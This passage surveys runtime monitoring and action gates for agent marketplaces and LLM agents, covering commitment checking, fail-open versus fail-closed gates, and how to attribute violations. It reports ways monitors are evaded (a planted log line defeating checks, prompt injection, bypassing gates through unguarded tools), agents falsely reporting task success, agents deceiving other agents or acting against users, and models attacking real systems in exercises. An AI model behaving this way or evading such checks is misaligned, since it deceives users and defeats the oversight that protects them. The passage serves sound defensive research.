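The rules are commitments in temporal logic. By announcing a price, the auctioneer commits to selling the fish at that price if it gets a suitable bid. By saying *Yes* at 40, B1 commits to eventually paying 40 if it gets the fish. A *No* creates no commitment. The protocol frees the auctioneer from its commitment if several bidders say *Yes*, and frees a bidder from paying for spoiled fish. The checking program evaluates the formulas on the local model. Because the formulas require payment only "eventually", a missing payment counts as a violation by B1 only once the auction is known to be over, unless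 the platform adds a deadline.

For this to work, an agent must learn what happens to the commitments it is owed. Venkatraman and Singh therefore specified which agents must receive each message. For example, a debtor that delegates a commitment must tell both the new debtor and the creditor. They proved that when agents follow these patterns, a creditor always sees the messages that create and resolve a commitment to it. Checking a rule against an agent's local model also gives the same result as checking it against a complete global model, as long as the agent sees all the commitments the rule mentions.

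That condition matters in the fish market. If B1 backs out after a successful bid, the auctioneer can tell at once, because B1's commitment was to the auctioneer. But if the auctioneer fails to deliver after B1's *Yes*, B1 cannot ordinarily tell whether the auctioneer has cheated, because B2 may also have said *Yes*, which would release the auctioneer from its commitment. The bidders can find out by pooling their messages. In a real fish market everybody hears every shout, so anyone present could check alone.

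The method assumes that every message arrives and that nobody forges timestamps. The second assumption is doubtful when agents compete. For example, an auctioneer's agent could alter its counters to make a late price change appear to precede a bid.

### A clean record proves little about the agent

Venkatraman and Singh also state the main limit of monitoring, which is that it can disprove the claim that agents are built correctly but cannot verify it. A single bad execution proves that the system does not always follow the protocol, but agents that behave well in one execution may still violate it in another.

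Suppose a merchant's agent has delivered 10,000 tents on time, but its code takes the money and ships nothing if an order exceeds 5,000 euros. Until a customer places such an order, its traces are identical to an honest agent's. Collecting more traces will eventually reveal faults that occur at random, but it won't reliably reveal one triggered only by rare, profitable orders.

Repetition in an agent's behaviour also doesn't prove that a monitor has seen all of it. In a model with finitely many states, a repeated state closes a loop, which some model-checking methods use. But Bauer and colleagues point out that an observer normally sees only a few of a system's variables. Two moments that look the same from outside can therefore differ inside the agent, for instance in its count of orders handled.

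### A working monitor for an agent platform

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) adds a monitor to JaCaMo, a framework for programming agents together with their environment and organisation. A component called the Sniffer observes all messages between the agents. An adapter converts each message into a standard format and sends it to the monitor, which reports whether the message breaks any rule. If it does, the adapter informs a special agent that can warn the agents involved.

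They tried the monitor in a system that helps staff allocate hospital beds, in which people chat with an assistant agent and other agents check or optimise the plans. One of the rules requires agents to answer a question before anything else happens. In slightly simplified notation it is

{let *a*, *b*; *question*(*a*, *b*) *answer*(*b*, *a*)}*

The star means the pattern can repeat any number of times. When the assistant asks the optimiser a question, the monitor sets *a* to the assistant and *b* to the optimiser. The next message has to be an answer from the optimiser to the assistant. If any other message arrives, the monitor has no permitted transition and reports a violation. The rule isn't tied to particular agents, so it also covers agents that join the platform later.

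The rule detects a wrong message but not silence, so if the optimiser never answers and nobody else sends anything, the monitor waits indefinitely. The rule also permits only one open question at a time across all messages, so on a busy marketplace, a question between two unrelated agents would count as a violation. The rule language has an operator for interleaved sequences that could address this, or a platform could give each conversation its own copy of the monitor.

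Another rule in the case study applies to the human user. After asking the assistant to validate a bed plan and receiving the result, the user must give one of the listed replies, such as allocating the patients or declining to, before changing the subject. Engelmann and colleagues present the case study as a demonstration and do not measure how often the monitor is wrong.

The Sniffer can observe every message because all the agents run inside JaCaMo. Agents that call each other over A2A would first need a way to deliver their messages to the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes AgenticRV, which connects several kinds of monitor to MCP and A2A traffic and can also block an agent's actions.

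### Central and distributed observers

A central observer can detect a double sale only if it receives every participant's messages. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) describes this assumption as too strong for some distributed systems and uses one log per participant instead. A set of logs passes if the messages can be interleaved into at least one execution that the specification permits. The method derives a small verifier for each participant from the specification and reuses it for every new set of logs, so the time for a local check grows linearly with the log's length.

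The two kinds of observer can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of coding agents in which one runs tests and another, the Committer, merges new code if the tests have passed. The tests pass and the Committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the Committer decides to merge before the message about the failure arrives. A central log sorted by sending time shows the failure before the merge, so a monitor reading that log would block the merge, even though merging was correct given what the Committer knew.

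A monitor can better judge whether the code is safe from the central log, and whether the Committer followed its rules from the Committer's own view. A marketplace has the same problem when a merchant withdraws an offer while the customer's *accept* is already on its way. The protocol has to specify whether a withdrawal takes effect when the merchant sends it or when the customer receives it. A rule that requires an agent to react to something it cannot learn about is a fault in the protocol.

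Bollig's monitors run inside the agents' workflow. Every message carries a vector clock and a summary of what the sender knows about the other agents, and each agent uses these to evaluate its rules. If two messages from the same sender arrive in the wrong order, the clocks show which is newer, so the older message cannot overwrite the newer information. Bollig proved that each agent computes the correct value of a rule for the information that has reached it, and the proof of the central theorem was checked by computer.

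The monitor adds little overhead for small teams. With four agents and the full merging rule, it took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a fixed rule, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. But every participant has to run the monitoring code and pass on its information honestly, which is easier to require of a platform's own agents than of agents run by strangers.

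### Lost, reordered and unseen messages

Gaps in the record can make a monitor report violations that did not happen or miss ones that did. For example, under two of the rules for order 17, the merchant must not send the *goods* before the *accept*, and the customer must pay within 30 days of delivery.

| What actually happened | Problem with the record | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
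| The merchant shipped after the *accept* | The *accept* is missing | Violated by the merchant | Satisfied |
| The merchant shipped after the *accept* | *goods* enters the log before the *accept* | Violated by the merchant | Satisfied |
| The customer paid on time | The *payment* is missing | Violated by the customer | Satisfied |
| The customer never paid | *goods* is missing | Undecided | Violated |

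A monitor's final verdict applies only to the trace it has read. If the missing *accept* arrives an hour later, the monitor cannot leave its violated state, which has no outgoing transitions. A platform should therefore keep the trace behind each verdict and rerun the monitor when the record changes. Vector clocks can help because a timestamp shows how many events each agent had taken part in by then, so an observer can sometimes detect a gap in its log and wait before giving a verdict. Even with a complete record, a missing payment may be the fault of the customer's agent or of the payment service, and determining which is a separate task.

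Logs from different machines often start and stop at different times. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker for logs that are missing events at the beginning or the end. It simulates steps that could have happened outside the recorded period and checks whether adding them would produce a permitted execution. If a log begins with *goods*, for example, the checker can assume that the *accept* came earlier. This avoids many false reports of violations, but it also misses the violation when a merchant really did ship without an *accept*.

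### Rules and language models

A rule-based monitor needs labels showing which messages count as *goods* or *payment*. Labelling is easy if the messages have fixed types, but agents on today's platforms also write free text. A language model can read the text and either judge the whole conversation itself or just label the events and leave the judgement to a rule-based monitor.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared the two approaches on logs of agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked meals in a text game and carried out simple science experiments. In one approach, language models judged compliance from the log and the rules in plain English. In the other, they only labelled what had happened at each step, and formula progression checked those labels against the rules. Even small models used as labellers matched or beat the most capable models used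 as judges. The judges became less accurate as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules grew. This is a serious weakness for commerce, where a payment may legitimately follow an invoice after one message or after several months.

The logical part of the combined system is reliable only if the labels are right. If the model labels "your tent is on its way" as *goods* when the merchant has only packed the parcel, the clock for the customer's payment starts too early. The comparison also took its correct answers from the same temporal monitor, run with perfect labels, so it tested labelling and temporal reasoning but not whether the formulas captured the intended meaning of the rules.

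Only some parts of a rule need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days in microseconds, whereas a language model needs seconds. But deciding whether a conflict is *material* takes judgement, and code that only looks for a mention of a conflict would approve every disclosure that contains one. Long rules are harder to divide correctly because every part has to go to the right checker. If each assignment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all parts of a ten-part rule are assigned correctly is only about 60%.

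Researchers have measured error rates mainly on single agents that use tools. *QuadSentinel* (2025) notes that safeguards for single agents often miss the messages between agents, so these error rates may not apply to a marketplace.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through an existing temporal monitor with five general rules, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes something or sends money. On runs from AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so every transfer looked unapproved, and the monitor gave the same verdicts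 as a simple keyword search would have.

More specific rules, such as checking where the account number for a transfer came from, did better when the record contained enough detail. But an attacker can write to the record. Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line in it, which defeated a naive version of this check in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each account number to the particular lookup that produced it.

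Rules written for a specific tool can be much more accurate. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translated the written instructions that accompany packaged agent tools into temporal rules and checked 152 labelled runs against them. The monitor caught 95.8% of the runs that broke a rule, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It relies on a complete record of tool calls, so it cannot detect anything that happens inside an opaque script.

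Where nobody has written rules, a program can learn a state machine from earlier traces and flag unusual behaviour. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), such a monitor raised no false alarms on one set of programming tasks at its strictest setting but caught only 11.3% of the failures.

Rules and language models tend to miss different faults, so a platform can catch more by using both. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of agents doing clinical work. A rule-based checker found 71% of them, a majority vote of language models found 87%, and the two together found 97%. A platform that acts on an alarm from either one also gets the false alarms of both.

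Neither method can establish from messages alone that a reported action took place. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report success when they have not done the job. On one set of tasks, where agents signalled completion with a database entry rather than a closing message, the best language-model judge scored 0.54 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The rate of false reports was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44 to 52% elsewhere in the same benchmark. On a marketplace, the carrier's tracking data could provide this verification.

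## Stopping an action before it takes effect

A monitor can report that a customer's agent has paid the wrong account, but by then the money has gone. To prevent the payment, a platform needs a gate, which holds an action until a check allows or blocks it. The check can be the same state machine that a monitor uses.

Without a gate, a forbidden action often goes through without any error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose tools carry out any correctly formed call. The policy exists only in a document that the agent's language model is supposed to follow. If an airline's agent requests a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool cancels the booking anyway, and the agent may report the job as complete.

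Some checks can find a problem too late to stop the agent from acting. The software kit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails* lets developers check a user's input, but by default the check runs at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but the agent may already have used its tools when the check finds a problem. Developers can switch to a blocking mode, in which the agent starts only after the input passes the check. OpenAI recommends this mode when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky.

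### Governors in electronic institutions

Two decades ago, researchers on open agent systems built whole platforms with gates that could stop an action before it took effect. They called these platforms electronic institutions because published rules determined which agents could take part in each activity and what they could say there. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents software that runs such an institution. The software assigns each agent a governor, a program on the platform's side that carries all messages between that agent and the others.

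1. The agent asks its governor to send the message.
2. The governor forwards the request to a scene manager, which runs one activity, such as a single auction.
3. The scene manager checks whether the protocol allows this message at this point and whether its content meets the constraints.
4. If so, the scene manager updates the state of the auction and sends the message to the recipients' governors, which pass it on. If not, the sender's governor reports the failure and nobody else receives the message.

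In one auction, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid 18 euros for zero units. The scene manager rejected the bid, so it never reached the other traders.

AMELI works with agents of any design, since an agent only has to open a channel to its governor. AMELI can also run different institutions without new code, because it loads the rules from a file.

A governor keeps a list of its agent's obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, for example, its governor records an obligation to pay and deletes it once the buyer has paid. The governor can withhold a forbidden message, which is enough to enforce a safety property, but it can't produce a missing one, so it can't make the buyer pay. AMELI can use time-outs to move an auction on when no agent sends a message, but the buyer still owes the money. Fornara and Colombetti (2008) observe in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*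 that autonomous agents in an open system can't be relied on to comply, so they enforce obligations through sanctions.

### Gates for today's agents

Agents that use A2A can call each other directly, so they have no governor between them unless the platform adds one. AgenticRV, which Angelo Ferrando presents in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, instead attaches gates to the software that agents already use. It has adapters for MCP, A2A and LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out an agent's work as a graph of steps. Each adapter converts activity into events in a common format. It holds some operations until the monitors return a result, but can only report others after they have happened.

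| Adapter | Operations it can hold | What it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Starting the graph, explicit changes to its state, calls to guarded tools | Individual steps, model calls, the branch taken |
| MCP | Opening a connection, calling a tool, reading a resource | Results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | Discovering agents, sending messages, requesting or cancelling tasks | Status updates, artifacts, replies |

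In the tent purchase, an adapter on the customer's side could hold an *accept* before it leaves. When the merchant's agent reports that the task is complete, the same adapter can only record the report.

AgenticRV selects the event fields that each monitor is allowed to receive and converts them into the form that monitor needs. For example, a temporal monitor might receive only the fact that a manager has approved a payment, while another monitor receives the account number and the amount. Monitors can also return results in different formats. AgenticRV translates these into a common set of verdicts, such as *permit*, *reject*, *inconclusive* and *error*, and a policy combines them. Under the policy in the main experiment, a single *reject* blocks the action.

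The policy uses only the common verdict and some control data, such as the monitor's priority and whether it answered in time, and not the monitor's original answer. An operator can therefore replace a monitor without changing any decisions if the new one always produces the same verdicts and control data. Ferrando proves this from the fact that a deterministic policy gives the same output for the same inputs. A replacement that gives the same verdicts but misses deadlines the original met doesn't qualify.

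### What a monitor has to see

Giving a monitor less information protects confidential data, but it can also make correct decisions impossible. Let obs(*τ*) be what the monitor sees of an execution *τ*, and let *b*(*τ*) be the correct answer for that execution. The monitor's view is sufficient if, for all executions *τ* and *τ′* that can occur on the platform,

obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) implies *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ′*).

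Ferrando proves that a monitor that always answers correctly can exist if and only if executions that look the same to it need the same answer. If two such executions needed different answers, the monitor would have to get one of them wrong. When the condition holds, each view has exactly one correct answer, so a function from views to answers exists, although the proof doesn't give a practical way to compute it.

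Suppose a company's purchasing agent may pay for an order only after a manager has approved it. In one execution, the manager approves order 17 and the agent asks to pay for order 17. In another, the manager approves order 17 but the agent asks to pay for order 18. If the monitor's view omits the order numbers, both executions appear as "approval, payment request", so the gate cannot allow the first payment and block the second. Blocking both would prevent the unapproved payment, but it would also stop the company from paying for the order its manager approved.

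Leaving out whole events can also cause errors. If an approval is valid for the next six events and the filter removes routine status messages, the monitor counts too few events and treats an expired approval as valid.

### Blocked attempts and completed effects

When a gate blocks a payment, the agent has still requested it. A monitor for the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved payment" switches permanently to *violated* at the first such request. This is correct for an audit, but if the same monitor controls the gate, the gate will block all of the agent's later payments, including approved ones.

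Resetting the monitor after every blocked request would remove this problem but could also erase information the gate still needs, such as the manager's ban on a certain merchant. The next payment to that merchant might then go through. The opposite error is to count a blocked attempt as a completed effect, which would record the bill for the tent as paid although no money had moved.

In Ferrando's solution, the gate checks each new request against the effects that have actually occurred. Let *u* be the sequence of completed effects, *x* the effect the agent requests, and *L* the set of permitted sequences. *L* must describe a safety property, so every beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted. The gate releases *x* only if the sequence *ux* is in *L*. If the purchasing agent asks to pay for order 18 without approval, the gate blocks the request and *u* stays the same. The agent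 can then pay for order 17, which the manager approved. A separate audit monitor can record the blocked attempt.

### When prevention works

Ferrando proves that the completed effects always form a permitted sequence under four assumptions:

- Every effect passes through a gate.
- The system decides on and carries out effects one at a time, so the gate checks the sequence as it really is.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every effect that would lead outside *L*, and the effect waits for its answer.
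- If a monitor rejects an effect or fails to answer, the gate actually stops the effect.

The proof is by induction on the sequence of completed effects. The empty sequence is permitted. A blocked request leaves the sequence unchanged, and the gate releases a request only if the sequence would still be permitted with that request's effect added. Each of the proof's assumptions can easily fail in practice.

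An agent may be able to bypass a check. OpenAI's tool checks apply to developer-defined functions, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. An agent with a guarded payment function might therefore pay through a web page instead. Where the check runs matters even more on an open platform. AgenticRV's adapters run in the agent's own software, so a dishonest developer can leave them out. AMELI's governors run on the platform's side, where the developer can't remove them, but they can't stop agents from dealing with each other elsewhere.

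Two actions may also reach the gate at the same moment. Suppose a purchasing agent has 200 euros left and requests two payments of 120 euros. If the gate checks the second payment before the first has gone through, both pass and the agent overspends. An accurate log will show the mistake but won't prevent it. The gate has to treat the check and the release as a single step, so other payments from the same budget must wait until that step is complete.

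The monitor may fail to recognise a violation. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that the monitors in its system for governing robots missed 38.7% of violations. Software agents have weak checks too. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. The program made checks both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% had all the checks the researchers judged necessary. One coding agent, Codewhale, checked whether the model's reply contained code before running it, but not whether anyone had approved running it. Ferrando's proof assumes that the monitor is correct, though developers can sometimes prove this for a piece of guard code before they install it.

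The gate may crash or get no response from a monitor. A setting that many developers never change then determines whether the action goes ahead.

### Seven paths through an incident

Ferrando tested AgenticRV on an agent that responds to computer incidents and can make a destructive repair and send a report to outsiders. Two monitors check these actions. Reelay, an existing temporal monitor, permits the repair only if someone has approved it within the last six steps and the agent has saved a checkpoint within the last three. It also rejects reports labelled secret. The other monitor, a small program, reads the report itself and checks that the destination is on a list of allowed addresses and that the text doesn't contain a particular marker for a secret key.

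A script ran through seven paths, one of which was entirely safe. The other six included a missing approval, an outdated approval, a report to a forbidden address, a secret report, a secret report labeled as harmless, and a secret report followed by a legitimate one. Six of the 34 requests in these paths were unsafe.

| Monitors switched on | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests that the gate stopped |
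|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Just Reelay | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Just the report monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Reelay and the report monitor | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Reelay on its own let through the report sent to the forbidden address and the one with the wrong label. The report monitor let through the repairs with a missing or outdated approval. The gate allowed a legitimate request that the agent made after a blocked one, so the blocked attempt didn't shut the agent down.

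Another experiment tested what happens when a monitor observes too little of an agent's activity. The agent received approvals through LangGraph but sent its reports through MCP, and each report needed an approval for its own incident. Seven more paths contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe.

| What the temporal monitor saw | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
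|---|---|---|
| Both channels, with incident identifiers | 0 | 0 |
| Both channels, without incident identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only, with incident identifiers | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifiers, an approval for incident A allowed a report on incident B. With MCP alone, the monitor detected no approvals, so the gate blocked both legitimate reports.

Ferrando wrote the rules and chose the requests that break them, so a score of zero shows that the gate applied its rules correctly in these cases. It doesn't measure how often a real agent would try something unsafe or whether the rules cover everything that could go wrong. In four further runs, a small language model chose the actions and the gate blocked the requests it was meant to block, but each scenario ran only once. None of the experiments involved agents on remote servers, simultaneous requests or an attacker trying to bypass the gate.

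The gate adds about a millisecond. A single-step LangGraph graph took 0.22 milliseconds to run without AgenticRV, 0.92 with its adapter and 1.33 with one monitor. A call to a guarded tool took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 with eight. The monitors in this test responded immediately, so these times don't include any real checking.

### Rules for individual actions

AgenticRV leaves the choice of rule language to the operator. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a simple one. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A rule for a purchasing agent could look like this:

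```
rule @confirm_new_merchant
trigger Payment
check !is_known_merchant
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any payment, the program checks whether the merchant is known. If it isn't, the agent pauses and a person decides whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or prompt the agent's language model to reconsider. Prompting the model is the weakest response, because the model's output then determines what happens next.

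The team tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, do household tasks or drive, all in simulations or benchmark tasks. In the coding tests, the agent tried to run 422 programs after receiving risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs they did not flag, 58 did not contain the fault that the instructions had asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The team then reviewed the 333 flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

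In the household tests, the agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions with AgentSpec switched on, compared with between 0 and 79% without it, depending on the type of hazard. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds.

These rules worked partly because the people who wrote them knew the dangers in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. In the household tests, 96% of the actions that the model's rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about stoves that missed a kettle full of wine. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all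 pouring to prevent spills, which would have stopped the agent from watering a plant. A marketplace that asks a model to turn its policies into rules should expect both kinds of error.

### Predicting a violation

A gate that checks only the next action may block an agent too late. If a customer's agent orders ten tents from different merchants and then runs out of money, blocking the tenth payment leaves the customer in breach of a commitment. Stopping the agent before it sent the last *accept* would have been better. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such problems from an agent's past behaviour.

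ProbGuard describes each moment by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination is a state. The program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and estimates the probability of each move as

P(*s* → *s′*) = (*n*(*s*, *s′*) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*(*s*)),

where *n*(*s*, *s′*) is the number of recorded moves from *s* to *s′*, *n*(*s*) is the number of all moves from *s*, and *k*(*s*) is the number of states that can follow *s*. Adding one to each count prevents a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it didn't occur in the recordings. From these estimates, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this is below a threshold *θ*, it intervenes. For example, it might calculate an 86% chance of staying safe when the agent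 is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and intervene because the threshold is 90%.

ProbGuard can either stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions. The results for household tasks show how much each option costs.

| Intervention | Threshold *θ* | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
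| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour mainly because it blocks most of what the agent tries to do. Warnings leave the agent much more useful, but it can ignore them, so they don't satisfy Ferrando's assumption that a rejection stops the action.

In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

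Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 recorded runs. A formal bound on the error would have required 185 to 1,016 runs per model in the driving tests and 530 to about 100,000 in the household tests. The bound also assumes that an agent's future depends only on its current state. ProbGuard works only if the agent behaves as it did in the recordings, which is a greater problem for a marketplace. It would miss the merchant's agent that cheats only on orders above 5,000 euros, unless the recordings contain such an order. AgentSpec can block any order above that amount without a recorded example, but only if somebody thinks of writing the rule.

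### Failing open or failing closed

A gate that gets no usable answer can let the action proceed (failing open) or block it (failing closed). *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, fails closed, blocking a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns something unreadable or can't be reached. The reasoning is that leaked data can't be recovered, whereas a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences the developer.

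Other tools fail open by default, meaning they let an action proceed if the check itself breaks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers run their own script before each tool call. According to documentation from 2025, exit code 2 blocks the call, but any other error code lets it proceed, so a script that crashes because of a typo usually would not block anything. Newer versions have a setting that blocks the action when the script fails.

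*Harnessing Embodied Agents* fails closed by default but warns that halting everything can itself cause failures when time is short. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by language models. The gate blocks ordinary actions whenever a check fails but authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. A marketplace could similarly block payments during an outage but still let agents cancel orders.

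Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested how the gate in a product called Oathpost behaves when the systems behind it fail. The gate saves each decision to a database before announcing it. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and software on the agent's side either refuses the action or lets it run and records that it did. In 70 runs, 65 of them with faults such as a crashed database or a broken network connection, every decision that reached an agent was in the database.

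Further end-to-end runs tested both settings by crashing three different components. The agents that failed closed had 364 actions refused, and none of their actions ran without a recorded permission. The agents that failed open ran every action, including 103 without any decision from the gate. Oathpost fails open by default, so customers who want the stricter behaviour have to select it.

The database records decisions, not completed actions. In the 70 runs, it included 287 decisions that never reached the agent and 4,548 that arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting. An auditor who counts every recorded permission as a payment will therefore include some payments that never happened.

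Saving each decision first also limits the gate's speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation could get about 58 decisions per second before the slowest 1% took more than half a second. Each of the gate's worker processes accepts at most 64 requests at a time and turns away the rest, which looks the same as an outage to an agent. An attacker who floods the gate could therefore stop honest agents from trading if they fail closed, or get their own agent past the gate if it fails open.

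A gate that fails closed can make an honest agent break a rule. Suppose the customer has until the end of day 33 to pay for the tent, and its agent tries to pay that afternoon while the gate is down. The gate holds the payment, the deadline passes, and the monitor reports a violation by the customer. A platform that uses both tools should log its own outages and extend the deadlines they affect.

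## Deciding which agent is rogue

A violation doesn't prove that an agent is rogue, because an outage of the platform's own gate can make an honest agent miss a deadline. Before punishing an agent, the platform has to find out which agent caused the violation and why.

### Four causes of the same violation

In a network or platform fault, the agent did its part but something between the agents failed. In a bug, the agent's own code or instructions make it break the rule, although nobody wanted that. In a takeover, an outsider gains control of the agent, for example by planting instructions in text that its language model reads. The fourth cause is intent, where the owner set up the agent to cheat or the agent's model knowingly takes a forbidden step. A network or platform fault doesn't make an agent rogue, but the other three causes do, even if the owner is blameless.

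Suppose the trace of order 17 is ⟨*request*, *offer*, *accept*, *goods*⟩ and no payment has arrived by the end of day 33. Any of the four causes could explain the missing payment.

| Cause | What may have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Network or platform fault | The customer's agent paid on day 30, but the payment service lost the transfer | The payment service's log; other customers' payments that went missing on the same day |
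| Bug | The agent filed the bill under order 71 and is still waiting for one for order 17 | The same error with other merchants |
| Takeover | A web page that the agent read on day 10 contained the line "order 17 has already been settled" | The text in the agent's input; normal payment without that text |
| Intent | The owner told the agent not to pay merchants abroad, who are unlikely to sue | The agent's instructions; unpaid bills from foreign merchants only |

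If the merchant reported *goods* without sending a parcel, however, the merchant's agent is the one that broke the rules.

An agent can also break a commitment because another agent misled it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings for professors and students. In one test, an agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The deception worked in every run where all agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30% of runs where one agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had refined the attack on the all-GPT-5.4 setup. Some deceived agents changed their calendars even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation.

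In such a trace, the agent that drops its appointment is the victim. The agent that sent the false message may not have been lying. The models refused direct requests to lie, but an owner could tell their agent something false as if it were fact, and the agent would pass it on. Chugh and colleagues conclude that it is often impossible to tell deception from honest communication, for instance when a claim can only be verified later.

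Sometimes the agent acts against its own owner. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and used some form of deception. If the customer's agent acted this way, its owner may learn about the unpaid tent only from the merchant's complaint.

One way to separate the causes is to rerun the agent on the same inputs with one thing changed. Anthropic did this after its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models might have mistaken the systems for part of a simulation, so the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A mistake about the setting therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

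The developer could rerun the customer's agent on order 17 without the suspicious web page. If the agent usually pays without the page and usually doesn't pay with it, the page is probably the cause. A single rerun proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The test also requires running the agent itself. On an open platform, the accused owner normally controls the agent and could quietly run a corrected version.

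### Linking messages to agents

A platform can only look for the cause once it knows which agent sent which message. Digital signatures provide most of this information. An agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the message since.

Agentverse, a platform that the company Fetch.ai developed for hosting and finding agents, ties an agent's identity to its key. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that each agent has a cryptographically derived address, which a public register lists with the agent's location and the protocols it supports. To open the mailbox that stores its messages, an agent has to pass a challenge-response test, in which the platform sends a fresh value and the agent signs it to prove that it holds the key.

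A2A's signed Agent Cards let a customer check that a merchant's card came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has replaced the web address on it. The signature does not cover the messages the agent sends later. If the customer's agent logs in with a password and sends an *accept*, the merchant knows who sent it but cannot prove this to the platform, because the merchant could have written the log entry itself. If the customer's agent signs the *accept*, the merchant can show it to anyone as proof of who sent it.

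The signature also has to cover the terms of the deal. If the agent signs only the word "accept", a dishonest merchant could attach that signature to an offer for 200 euros instead of 120. The signed text should include the order number, item, price, receiver and date.

The platform also needs a log that the accused cannot alter. A common technique is to chain the entries with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if the text changes. If *m*ᵢ is the *i*-th message, its code is

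*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ).

Each code depends on all earlier messages. If someone changes the *offer* in step 2 of the tent purchase, the codes for steps 2 to 5 no longer match. Whoever keeps the log could recalculate them all, so the other parties need to keep a copy of a recent code. They need one even when the operator keeps the log, because the operator is a suspect whenever a platform fault could explain a violation.

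A chained log shows that nobody has changed its entries, but it can still be incomplete. For example, a customer's agent might never record that the *goods* arrived. Signed receipts help if the receiver agrees to issue them. Otherwise the platform has to carry the messages itself, as the governors in AMELI did.

The log must also still exist when someone complains. Dey and Viradecha found that Agentverse keeps an agent's logs only for a rolling window and offers no way to search them. A merchant that complains after that window has passed will have to rely on its own records.

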